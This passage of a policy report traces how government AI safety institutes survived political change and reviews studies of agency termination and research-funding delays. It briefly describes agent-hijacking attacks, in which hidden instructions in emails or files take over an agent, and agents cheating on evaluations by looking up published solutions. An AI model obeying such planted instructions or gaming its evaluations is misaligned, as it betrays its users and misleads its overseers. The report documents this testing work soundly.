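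In the same month it published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file so that an AI agent reading it follows those instructions instead of the user's. Newly designed attacks took over an agent built on Anthropic's Claude in 81% of tests, compared with 11% for the strongest attack already known.

### The first months of the Trump administration

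Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. This removed the tasks the institute had been working through, but it did not abolish the institute, because the order had not created it. Three days later Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or withdraw whatever conflicted with the new policy. Staff had to keep working without knowing which of their projects would pass the review.

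Kelly left in early February and later joined Anthropic. The institute's staff stayed away from the international AI summit in Paris that month.

News outlets reported in mid-February that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, including most of the institute's staff. In early March, NIST dismissed 73 people but spared the institute. Federal employees usually serve a year on probation, or two years in some kinds of post, and have few rights of appeal until it ends. Colleagues who had spent twenty years in NIST's laboratories were much safer, so NIST's long history did not protect the institute's recent recruits.

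In March the institute revised the agreement for members of its research consortium, which included companies, universities and nonprofits. The new agreement removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills that the institute wanted, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". Nobody lost a post over the change, but it had a wider effect than the dismissals, since a university group that had been planning a project on fairness now had good reason to propose something else.

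### The turn to demonstrable risks

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new remit. The version now on the centre's website, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has nearly the same wording. Under this remit, the centre is industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems, and is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

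The word "demonstrable" is awkward for alignment researchers because nobody can now demonstrate that a model three generations ahead will deceive its overseers, whereas a tester can already demonstrate that a model helps a novice plan a cyber-attack.

But the remit is broader than that suggests. By the autumn of 2026, enough reports had emerged of agents escaping their makers' control that some misaligned behaviour was plainly demonstrable. The instruction to look for backdoors in foreign models also requires methods that alignment researchers want for every model, since finding covert behaviour is much the same technical problem in a Chinese system as in an American one. A determined manager could probably have justified a small interpretability team on those grounds.

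Nobody seems to have done so. In March 2026, CAISI's chief of staff presented the centre's five focus areas to NIST's outside advisory committee: spreading the use of AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad to favour American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Alignment would fit only under secure deployment, and the programmes officials described in that area concerned attacks on agents.

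The same presentation listed tasks that the White House had given NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan contains over 90 recommended actions and names NIST in more than 25. One of these is a research programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI as a partner. This was the plan's clearest commitment to anything resembling alignment research, but it was missing from the list that NIST officials showed their committee. DARPA may be pursuing the programme anyway. If so, the US government's alignment research is based there, and changes at CAISI are a poor measure of its progress.

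### Three heads in one year

In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, an alignment researcher, to run CAISI. At OpenAI in 2023, Burns had led a study of whether a weak overseer can get good work out of a stronger system, a problem closely related to debate. The team trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks GPT-4 usually did much better than the weaker model, performing somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but still well below what it could do when trained on correct answers.

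Burns lasted four days as head of the centre. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that many people attributed the dismissal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's previous employer. Somebody in the administration was willing to appoint an alignment researcher, but if this explanation is right, somebody else was able to undo the appointment within the week for a reason unrelated to Burns's research.

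Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a Commerce official described the appointment as interim from the outset. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI, and Commerce officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. But in early November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the post was still vacant.

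A centre without a permanent head can continue testing models, because companies keep releasing them and the staff know what to do. A three-year programme needs someone with the authority to start it and a reasonable expectation of still being there in the second year, and no director appointed in 2026 had both.

The centre took its third name in the autumn. In late September, IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported that Trump would officially change the government's term for AI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, described the change as government-wide by mid-November. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. (This report keeps the older abbreviation.) The 2025 renaming came with a new remit, whereas this one replaced "AI" with "SI" in the existing remit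 and changed little else, so it is hardly evidence about the centre.

ABC News, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, a less visible change that may matter more. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office raised similar hopes and worries, but the British government announced it openly. CAISI's budget in November was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's and no more than in 2024. The president's science adviser had told lawmakers in January that the centre would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells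 lawmakers*). In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

### What continued and what stopped

Much of the institute's technical work continued under the new name. Its agent-hijacking research is the best example of work that continued across the change of president. NIST told its advisers that by March 2026 CAISI had built a complete imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, so that testers could attack agents in a believable workplace. CAISI had also built a system that tries many versions of an attack, keeps those that work best, and varies them again. This measures how much effort it takes to break a particular model. Many security benchmarks don't measure this because they use a fixed set of attacks, which makes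 models look safer than they are against an attacker who adapts.

The new remit helped this work because CAISI could use the same tools to show that Chinese models were easier to hijack than American ones. Officials in the new administration cared about that comparison.

CAISI also studied how agents cheat on evaluations to score higher. For example, an agent asked to solve a hacking puzzle might find the published solution online and get full marks, and the tester would learn nothing about its skill. Evaluators need to catch this cheating to measure skill accurately, but it is also a small, present-day case of the central problem in alignment, in which a system pursues the measure instead of what its designers wanted. This is probably the closest CAISI has come to alignment research. The study is finished and was not part of a long-horizon programme.

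CAISI kept its relations with companies and later expanded them. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the centre had made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its earlier ones to fit Lutnick's directions. The new agreements covered tests before and after release and some targeted research. The consortium had more than 280 members in December 2024 and more than 290 in March 2026. NIST (2026) described three workshops that CAISI held in 2025 about monitoring AI systems once they are in use.

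CAISI's openness suffered most. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The halt was not total, since CAISI later completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, which NIST announced. But Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a topic it had been vocal about and that the Action Plan had specifically asked it to study.

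CAISI still publishes its methods but has largely stopped publishing what it finds when it applies them to the most capable models. ABC News slightly overstated the change in November when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST has since issued a draft under the centre's newest name on how to measure the extra ability that AI gives its users, with comments open until 22 February 2027. It has also issued a set of practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems.

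The White House has disclosed just as little about its own rules for testing AI models. It finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

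Secrecy of this kind does limited harm to an evaluation, whose main readers are officials and the company concerned, but it does more harm to alignment research. Outside researchers cannot find flaws in results they have not seen, and if the government team breaks up, nobody else can resume the work from its papers.

| Work planned or under way by January 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing new models under agreements with developers | Continues, with more companies |
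| Cyber, biological and chemical tests with other agencies | Continues |
| Research on hijacking agents | Continues, with better tools |
| Guidelines on evaluation | Continues |
| Guidance on preventing misuse | Two drafts; missing from the guidelines NIST presented in March 2026 |
| Detecting AI-generated content | Continues in another part of NIST |
| Public reports on leading models | Largely stopped |
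| Alignment research | Never a separate programme; one study of agents that cheat |

It is hard to tell where staff who left the American institute went. ABC News reported departures without giving names or numbers, and NIST does not publish who has left or what they did next. Kelly went to Anthropic, but as a policy specialist. The British case is easier to follow because AISI had an alignment team, and some of its members took a research agenda with them when they moved to Resolution. The American institute had individual researchers with a background in alignment, but they worked on other things. When one of them leaves, the government loses a chance to start an alignment programme, but outsiders will not see a gap in its publications.

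### The international network

The United States also set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which the institutes work together. It hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. The ten founding members included the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the European Commission. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

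The new name leaves out "safety", which the British and American bodies had already dropped from their own titles. It also fairly describes what the members do together, which is to run the same tests in several languages and compare methods. Under the new name, the network has published key practices and open questions for measuring and evaluating AI. NIST's news pages record further joint work between CAISI and AISI, so technical staff in the two countries kept cooperating while their governments disagreed about much else.

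Some research funding was also lost. At the San Francisco meeting, the US government's contribution to a joint research fund on AI-generated content was to come through its foreign aid agency, USAID, which the Trump administration closed the following year. South Korea had pledged $1.8 million a year for four years to the same cause.

### Canada and Japan

Canada opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with a promise of C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than even the American centre receives, but the five-year promise lets researchers plan ahead. The industry department houses the institute and commissions research through two older bodies. The National Research Council, a government laboratory founded in 1916, carries out projects that ministers request. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity founded in 1982, runs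 a programme in which university researchers propose their own projects.

Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau, a fellow Liberal, as prime minister in March 2025 and won an election the next month. His new AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon said that Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation and would now focus more on the economic benefits. Within weeks, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR joined the British Alignment Project as funders, so this shift evidently did not stop either body from spending money on alignment. But it was a change of emphasis within one party, and the five-year promise has not yet been tested under a government led by another.

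Japan's institute, the oldest of the three, opened in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body founded in 1970 that deals with cybersecurity, software and technical qualifications. About a dozen ministries and agencies jointly direct it. It is funded annually, though its host agency has a five-year plan that runs to March 2028. Shigeru Ishiba succeeded Fumio Kishida, the prime minister who founded the institute, in October 2024, and Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba in October 2025. All three belong to the Liberal Democratic Party, although the party's coalition partner changed when Takaichi took office. Her government promised to strengthen the institute and enlarge its staff in the AI plan it adopted in December 2025.

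Japan AISI has published steadily, mostly practical guides to evaluating AI systems and testing them by simulated attack. Its guidance on responding to AI incidents starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". Standard computer security procedures rely on engineers being able to work out why a system acted as it did. With AI they often cannot, so an organisation may shut down far more than it needs to. Japan AISI therefore asks organisations to judge their systems also on whether people can see what the system is doing and whether they can contain it.

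This is sensible work on the AI systems that Japanese companies are installing now. A new prime minister has little reason to stop it, and a new employee can pick it up from the documents. Japan's experience is reassuring about whether a small technical office can survive, but it has little bearing on long-horizon alignment research, because the institute has not made that a main part of its work.

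### South Korea

South Korea is the most useful comparison because its governing party changed after a political crisis. The science ministry opened the country's AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory dating from 1976. Six days later, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached him within two weeks, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the election on 3 June, coincidentally the same day Lutnick renamed the American institute.

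The South Korean institute kept its name, its host and its first director, Kim Myung-joo, through the change of government. It continued to take part in the international network, and that July it published joint tests of AI agents with other institutes. Lee's government was at least as ambitious about AI as its predecessor and declared that it aimed to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, but it did not treat the institute as an obstacle to that aim.

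One reason is probably the general AI law that the Assembly passed on 26 December 2024, after impeaching Yoon. The law provides for an institute of this kind and passed with 260 of 264 votes, so the institute was part of both parties' policy when Lee took office. It had opened only a week before the crisis and had not had time to become associated with Yoon, whereas the American institute had spent fourteen months as part of an AI policy that Trump had promised to repeal.

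In South Korea, the biggest change was the increased demand on the institute's time. The AI law that came into force in January 2026 put safety duties on the developers of very large models. Companies needed guidelines on how to comply, and the institute was the obvious place to find people to help write and apply them. It has a research division, but its early work was mostly on evaluation, policy and standards, and the law pushed it further in that direction. Legislation can secure an institute's future but also give it more short-term work.

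ETRI and the institute depend on yearly budgets, apart from the four-year pledge for research on AI-generated content. That pledge began under one party and will end in 2028 under another, so it is a small test of whether funding continues when the party in power changes.

### Whether an old host protects a young institute

All four governments put their institutes inside existing bodies or ran the research through them. This arrangement saves time, because the host already has a payroll, a legal department and a reputation. People also hope it gives the work some protection, reasoning that politicians will hesitate to damage a respected institution.

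| Country | Host and founding date | Funding promise | Political change since the institute opened | Main change in the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST, 1901 | About $10 million, decided yearly | New president from the other party, January 2025 | Turn to security and competition with China; fewer public reports |
| Canada | Industry department, with the National Research Council (1916) and CIFAR (1982) | C$50 million over five years | New prime minister, same party, March 2025 | Research grants began, some of them for alignment |
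| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, 1970 | Yearly budgets within the host's five-year plan | Two new prime ministers, same leading party | More practical guidance; promise of a larger staff |
| South Korea | ETRI, 1976 | Yearly budgets, with one four-year research pledge | New president from the other party, June 2025 | More work on applying the AI law |

NIST is the oldest of the technical hosts and probably the best known, but its institute fared worst. NIST's age could not make up for its exposure to political control, because it is an agency of the Commerce Department, the president appoints its director, and the secretary can give it instructions. In 1953, a commerce secretary forced out the director of its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards. ETRI and CIFAR are further from ministers' control, but the Alan Turing Institute's experience in Britain shows that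 such distance does not guarantee protection.

Being part of NIST gave the institute some continuity. After two changes of name, a mass-dismissal scare and three heads in a year, the centre still exists, has a budget and issues guidelines in NIST's series. When it lost its director, NIST's own director could step in the same day. The work that survived best was measuring things, writing guidelines and bringing companies together to agree on standards, which NIST has always done.

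The other countries fit this pattern. Japan's institute writes practical guidance at an agency that has long written it for cybersecurity. South Korea's institute tests systems at an engineering laboratory. Canada supports open-ended research through a charity whose purpose is to support it, and has the most visible connection with alignment of the four countries. Perhaps a host protects the kind of work that its staff recognise as their own. In 2024, some NIST scientists reportedly objected to Christiano's appointment because of his links with effective altruism, a movement concerned partly with catastrophic risks from AI. A debate theorist would have found more allies at a mathematics institute.

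However, governments choose the host. A minister who wants guidelines will pick a standards agency, and the institute will then produce guidelines whether or not the host protects anything. That choice alone could explain why an institute's work resembles its host's.

Four cases are too few to settle this. If the American institute counts as a failure of protection and the other three as successes, and the four are treated as independent draws from the same population, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from less than 1% to about 81%. The cases are not independent, because the governments copied one another's designs and responded to the same models and incidents. In two of the three successes, the governing party stayed in power, so the host had little to protect the institute from.

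Britain's AISI had no long-established host, yet its alignment agenda survived a change of party, so such a host is not necessary for continuity. The American case suggests that it is not sufficient either. A change of party does not by itself explain why the United States differed, because Britain and South Korea also had one. The new American government, however, had promised to undo its predecessor's AI policy. The American institute was also unusually poorly funded, was staffed almost entirely by people on probation, and had a word in its name that the new government disliked. Because all of these factors occurred together in one country, comparing five institutes cannot show how much each of them mattered.

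The effect of subject matter is even harder to isolate. The American, Japanese and South Korean institutes have had little alignment research for a new government to stop, and the Canadian programme has not faced a change of party. The only case so far of an established alignment agenda surviving a change of governing party is Britain in 2024, where the incoming ministers supported the institute.

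## How long public agencies last: the statistical studies

Five institutes, each about three years old, provide too little history to estimate how often public bodies close for political reasons. Political scientists have counted the closures of hundreds of older agencies, mostly in the United States and Britain. Their counts give a rough idea of an institute's risk of closure and what raises it.

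### Why agencies once looked immortal

The American political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first systematic count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He compared the organisations inside most US executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973. Of the 175 on the first list, 27, or about 15%, no longer existed in 1973. An organisation running at the start of a year therefore had, on average, only a 0.3% chance of ending during it (the hazard rate). The result seemed to confirm what most scholars already thought, that agencies gain clients and allies as they age and become ever harder to close.

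But an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1940 would be on neither list. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, followed the 63 federal bodies that opened during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. Just over half lasted no more than 12 years, and Kaufman's method would have missed all of them. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, which carry out many of the state's oldest functions, and admitted that this selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity".

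Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the problem by following agencies from their creation. Lewis used the US government's official manual to list 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, which matches the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's own text has 62%. Lewis's main analysis covered 6,477 agency-years (one agency for one year), so the average hazard rate was about 3.9% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's.

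Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, nor did the transfer of a whole agency to another department. By that test AISI has never been terminated, although it has had four names and two parent departments.

Lewis also left out research and educational bodies, such as the National Institute of Mental Health and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and offices too small for the manual to list. So the best-known death rate for American agencies does not cover the kind of body that would do alignment research.

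### What raises the risk

An American agency's risk of being terminated rose by about two-thirds when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because the agency then had fewer defenders. Lewis estimated that it more than tripled when control swung completely from one party to the other.

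The Bureau of Agricultural Economics is a good example because it did research. Its forecasts of cotton prices had angered members of Congress, and a community survey in Mississippi that touched on race had angered Southern conservatives. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the new agriculture secretary closed the bureau and gave its functions to two other agencies.

CAISI began under a Democratic president and a divided Congress, and has worked under a Republican president and Congress since January 2025. By Lewis's estimates, its risk of closure was about three times that of a similar agency with a friendly president and divided government. If that agency's risk were 3% a year, CAISI's would be about 10%, and CAISI would still have been more likely to survive until now than to close.

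Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to die as those that began by executive action. Among the New Deal bodies, Boin and colleagues found that those created by law lasted an average of 36.9 years, compared with 8.5 years for those that began by executive or departmental order. But the second group had only eight bodies, and some New Deal bodies existed only to provide emergency relief. Politicians may also legislate mainly for bodies they already expect to last. A statute probably helps, but giving one to an existing institute might not halve its risk of dying.

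An agency can also lose the support of the party that created it. Democratic presidents with Democratic Congresses closed 83% of the New Deal bodies that were abolished, even though a Democratic president and Congress had created them all.

An agency's age also affects its risk of being closed. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argued that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare bad news, such as a scandal or a public failure. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait until the evidence against it has built up. If this is right, the risk should be fairly low at first, rise as the agency's failures come to light, and fall again if it avoids further ones. The older theory predicted that the risk would be highest when the agency was new and would only fall after that.

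Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 agencies from the same data, leaving out those that were always meant to be temporary. To separate the two theories, they fitted a curve whose shape parameter is above 1 if the risk of termination falls steadily with age and below 1 if it rises first. They estimated 0.74, with the risk peaking between the fifth and twelfth years, depending on the model. AISI and CAISI turned three in November 2026, so if they follow the American pattern, their risk has not yet peaked.

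In the same study, an agency's risk of being closed was about a third lower when the federal deficit was $100 billion larger, in 1995 dollars, contrary to the common belief that agencies die when money is short. Carpenter and Lewis attribute this to the initial cost of closing an agency, since the government must pay off staff and move the work elsewhere. The effect was weaker once they allowed for the number of new agencies the government was creating, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of a hostile president.

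### The British evidence

*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) followed 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008, a period in which Labour replaced the Conservatives. It recorded 420 terminations in 5,713 agency-years, or about 7.4% a year. The political distance between the founding government and the current one made almost no difference to an agency's risk of termination. One might have expected a larger effect in Britain, where a government with a majority can usually pass the laws it wants.

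Regulators were about half as likely to be closed as bodies that represented consumers or other groups, perhaps because closing a regulator alarms investors. Bodies with their own staff and executive powers were less likely to be closed than advisory committees. Public debt generally raised the risk of closure, contrary to the American result on deficits, and raised it more under left-wing governments. High debt increased the risk for bodies in their third to seventh years, but not for younger or older ones.

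After the 2010 election, a Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition replaced Labour and abolished or merged many public bodies. This was another test of the effect of party, because the coalition could have singled out the bodies that Labour had set up. O'Leary (2015) found no significant effect of political turnover on which bodies the coalition chose to abolish or merge. Advisory bodies were five times as likely to be chosen as other types. Their number fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 about twelve years later, according to Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*.

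However, British ministers do seem to shut down bodies that are closer to them. James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016) studied executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 in *The Politics of Agency Death*. These agencies belong to a department but have their own chief executive and carry out defined tasks. They numbered about 140 at their peak, according to Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back?* Ministers tended to make their mark by closing agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on government funding were somewhat less likely to be closed.

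The two results are compatible, because a new minister from the same party may want a fresh start as much as one from the opposition. AISI is a directorate inside a department and is even less separate from ministers than an executive agency, so James and colleagues' findings are probably the better guide to its position. They suggest that good research alone would not save it and that its new fame has disadvantages too.

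| Study | Bodies followed | Period | Deaths | Approximate deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 in US executive departments in 1923 | 1923–1973 | 27 (15%) | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 new US agencies | 1946–1997 | 251 (59%) | 3.9% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of the same, without temporary ones | 1946–1997 | 227 (57%) | 3.6% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies | 1933–2007 | 47 (75%) | 2.5% |
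| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British arm's-length bodies | 1985–2008 | 420 (58%) | 7.4% |

The British rate is not directly comparable with the American ones. Greasley and Hanretty counted mergers, splits and other breaks in a body's identity as deaths, because a body that starts again under a new name has to rebuild its reputation. Almost half of their agency-years also came from advisory committees, which are easy to close. Someone could argue that AISI has already been through at least one change that counts as a death under their broad definition.

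### Mergers, new ministers and departing officials

A reorganisation can slow research even if the agency survives intact. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimated in *Making and Breaking Whitehall Departments* (2010) that creating a new department costs about £15 million in the first year for offices, computer systems and other direct expenses. Its *Creating and Dismantling Government Departments* (2019) estimated that lost productivity while staff adjust could cost up to £34 million more.

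These figures are for whole departments, and nobody has published one for AISI's move to the Cabinet Office. If each member of an eight-person alignment team lost a tenth of a working year to new payroll systems, security checks and briefings for new officials, the team would lose about ten months of one person's time. A three-year programme could absorb that once, but it would struggle if it happened every year. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, counted more than 90 reorganisations of departments and public bodies between May 2005 and June 2009, or almost two a month.

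Ministers change more often than departments do. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology existed for 41 months and had at least three secretaries of state, so they stayed less than 14 months on average. At that rate, there would be about four changes of minister during a five-year programme, and most would probably do it no harm.

Officials also move on. The Institute for Government estimated in *Moving On* (2019) that high staff turnover cost the British civil service up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. In the United States, research reported in Government Executive's *Who Is Most Likely to Leave Government During the First Year* (2017) found that turnover rose in agencies whose political leanings clashed with a new president's, reaching 6.5% among all employees and 10.2% among senior executives.

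Losses have been much heavier in the second Trump administration. The Partnership for Public Service's *Mission at risk* reported that the government had lost nearly 30% of its career senior executives since December 2024, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks, had lost over half of its own. The agency still exists, so a study of agency deaths would record no change.

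### The chance of finishing a long programme

If a programme faces the same hazard rate *h* every year, its chance of running for *n* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>, because it must survive each year in turn. The rates in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for alignment research.

| Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting three years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
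| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 15% | 61% | 44% | 20% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

A 15% risk of failure in each year compounds to a 56% risk over a five-year programme. If the team can get a useful result after three years instead of five, its chance of success rises from 44% to 61%, even with no change in the politics.

The measured termination rates imply better odds. A body with Lewis's average annual risk of 3.9% has an 82% chance of lasting five years, and one with the British rate of 7.4% has a 68% chance. But a programme can also end while the body that houses it survives. Suppose that each year there is a 4% chance that the institute closes, a 10% chance that a new remit rules out the work, and a 10% chance that the team loses people it cannot replace. If these risks are independent, the programme's yearly chance of survival is 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 78%. Its chance of running for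 five years without a break would be only 28%, compared with the institute's 82% chance of surviving that long.

A second funder can improve these odds. Suppose two funders each have a 15% chance of withdrawing each year, neither returns after withdrawing, and either could pay for the whole programme alone. Each has a 44% chance of lasting five years and a 56% chance of dropping out by then. If their decisions are independent, there is a 31% chance that both drop out (0.56 × 0.56), so the programme has a 69% chance of finishing.

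Two departments of the same government are not independent in this way, because one election or Treasury decision can remove both. We can see how much this matters by splitting each funder's 15% risk into a shared part, which hits both at once, and a separate part.

| Shared yearly risk | Chance of lasting five years with one funder | With two funders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 69% |
| 5% | 44% | 63% |
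| 10% | 44% | 55% |
| 15% (all of it) | 44% | 44% |

With a shared risk of 10%, the second funder adds 11 percentage points instead of 25. Adding a third or a tenth funder from the same government would not help much more, since the programme's chance of lasting five years could never exceed 59%, the chance that the shared event does not happen in that time. A foreign government or a foundation would be a better choice if it could carry on alone. Many joint funders pay only part of the cost, so losing one can stop the work even if the others stay.

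The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, but it is probably higher around elections and changes of minister. If the risk is 5% in a quiet year and 40% in the year after an election, a four-year programme has an 81% chance of finishing if it fits between two elections and a 51% chance if it runs across one. Starting soon after an election could therefore help as much as finding a second funder.

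### Organisations that die while their work continues, and the reverse

Counts of agency deaths can overstate or understate how much research ended. After Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, they closed the US Bureau of Mines and ended most of its functions, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. They also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Both closures count equally as agency deaths, although a biologist at the National Biological Service might have kept the same project and colleagues.

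Similarly, on a smaller scale, the British government dissolved the Apple and Pear Research Council in 2003, and a larger horticultural council took over its work. Greasley and Hanretty recorded the first council as a death and the second as a survival. This is correct for the organisations but does not show what happened to the research on apples and pears.

The opposite error, counting an agency as a survivor when it has lost some of its functions, is more worrying for alignment research. After the 2010 election, ministers considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency, but kept it and took away its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food matched its label. Three years later, when horse meat turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office connected the scandal with those changes.

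Carpenter and Lewis acknowledged that an agency can be effectively dead while it still legally exists, for example after deep budget cuts. They excluded such cases, partly because they thought them rare and often a step towards formal closure. That may be reasonable for a regulator with a large staff and fixed duties, but a research agenda that depends on five or six people is much easier to lose without a formal closure.

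More recent studies have tried to record smaller changes. *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?*, a study of 483 Dutch agencies set up between 1945 and 2012, treats the different kinds of reorganisation as separate outcomes and finds that they have different causes. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, in *Ministerial influence on the machinery of government*, studied how new ministers and coalitions changed the units inside Dutch ministries between 1980 and 2014. These units are closer in scale to an AI institute than whole agencies are.

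Greasley and Hanretty suggest, as one possible explanation for their British result, that arm's-length bodies may survive a change of government because they protect themselves by adjusting enough to the new ministers' wishes. If so, some of the bodies with the best survival records may have lasted because they gave up work that the new ministers did not want.

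## What happens to research when funding or leadership is interrupted: the natural experiments

Counts of agency closures don't show what happened to the research, or how soon a team that lost its funding or leaders returned to normal work. Economists have studied both questions using natural experiments, which compare groups affected by an outside event with similar groups that were not. Most of this work covers American medicine and biology, where good records show who received each grant and when, and none of it covers alignment research.

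### When money arrives late

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends much of its budget of about $40 billion a year on research grants. Its standard grant for an independent laboratory, the R01, lasts four or five years, and then the scientist in charge must apply to renew it. Congress usually misses the October deadline for passing a budget. Until it passes one, the NIH may delay renewals because it does not know how much it can spend. A laboratory can therefore win its renewal and still wait weeks or months for the money.

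In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) compared laboratories whose funding renewals came more than 30 days late with laboratories whose renewals came on time. Every laboratory was eventually renewed, so the comparison largely separates the effect of waiting from the effect of rejection. Tham used monthly payment records from 31 universities to measure how much more spending changed in the late group than in the on-time group. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out lasting differences between the laboratories.

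| | Laboratories with one R01 | Laboratories with several |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals on time / late | 284 / 72 | 528 / 165 |
| Typical number of people on the payroll | 4 | 8 |
| Fall in spending at the worst point | 96% | Little change |
| Fall in people paid, month after the old grant ended | 87% | 22% |

The single-grant laboratories took about nine months from the end of the old grant to catch up with the comparison group's spending. Over 16 months they spent 52% less than that group, equivalent to spending nothing for eight months. Part of the gap arose because laboratories that knew their grant would be renewed could start spending the new money up to 90 days early.

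Some people stayed off the payroll after the money returned. A year after the old grant ended, postdoctoral researchers from interrupted single-grant laboratories were still 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant than their counterparts elsewhere. The difference was 6 points for graduate students and 5 for research staff. Universities can sometimes cover an interruption from their own funds, but an administrator told Tham that it was easier to get this money for essentials like live animals than for salaries.

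Tham found no detectable effect on the number of papers the laboratories published over the next five years, or on citations to them, but thought the estimates too imprecise to rule one out. Scientists can write up old results while they wait, and the effects of a bad year may be spread over several later ones. The NIH may also renew the most promising projects first, but that would exaggerate any loss of papers caused by the delay, so it cannot explain why Tham detected none.

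The damage from government shutdowns depended partly on how officials handled them. The NIH's 27 institutes and centres manage their own budgets. In the 1996 financial year, when the federal government shut down twice, the National Cancer Institute renewed more than 40% of its continuing R01 grants late, compared with just over 10% at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The latter now describes itself as diligent about making awards from the temporary funds Congress provides before a full budget, and may have been in 1996 too.

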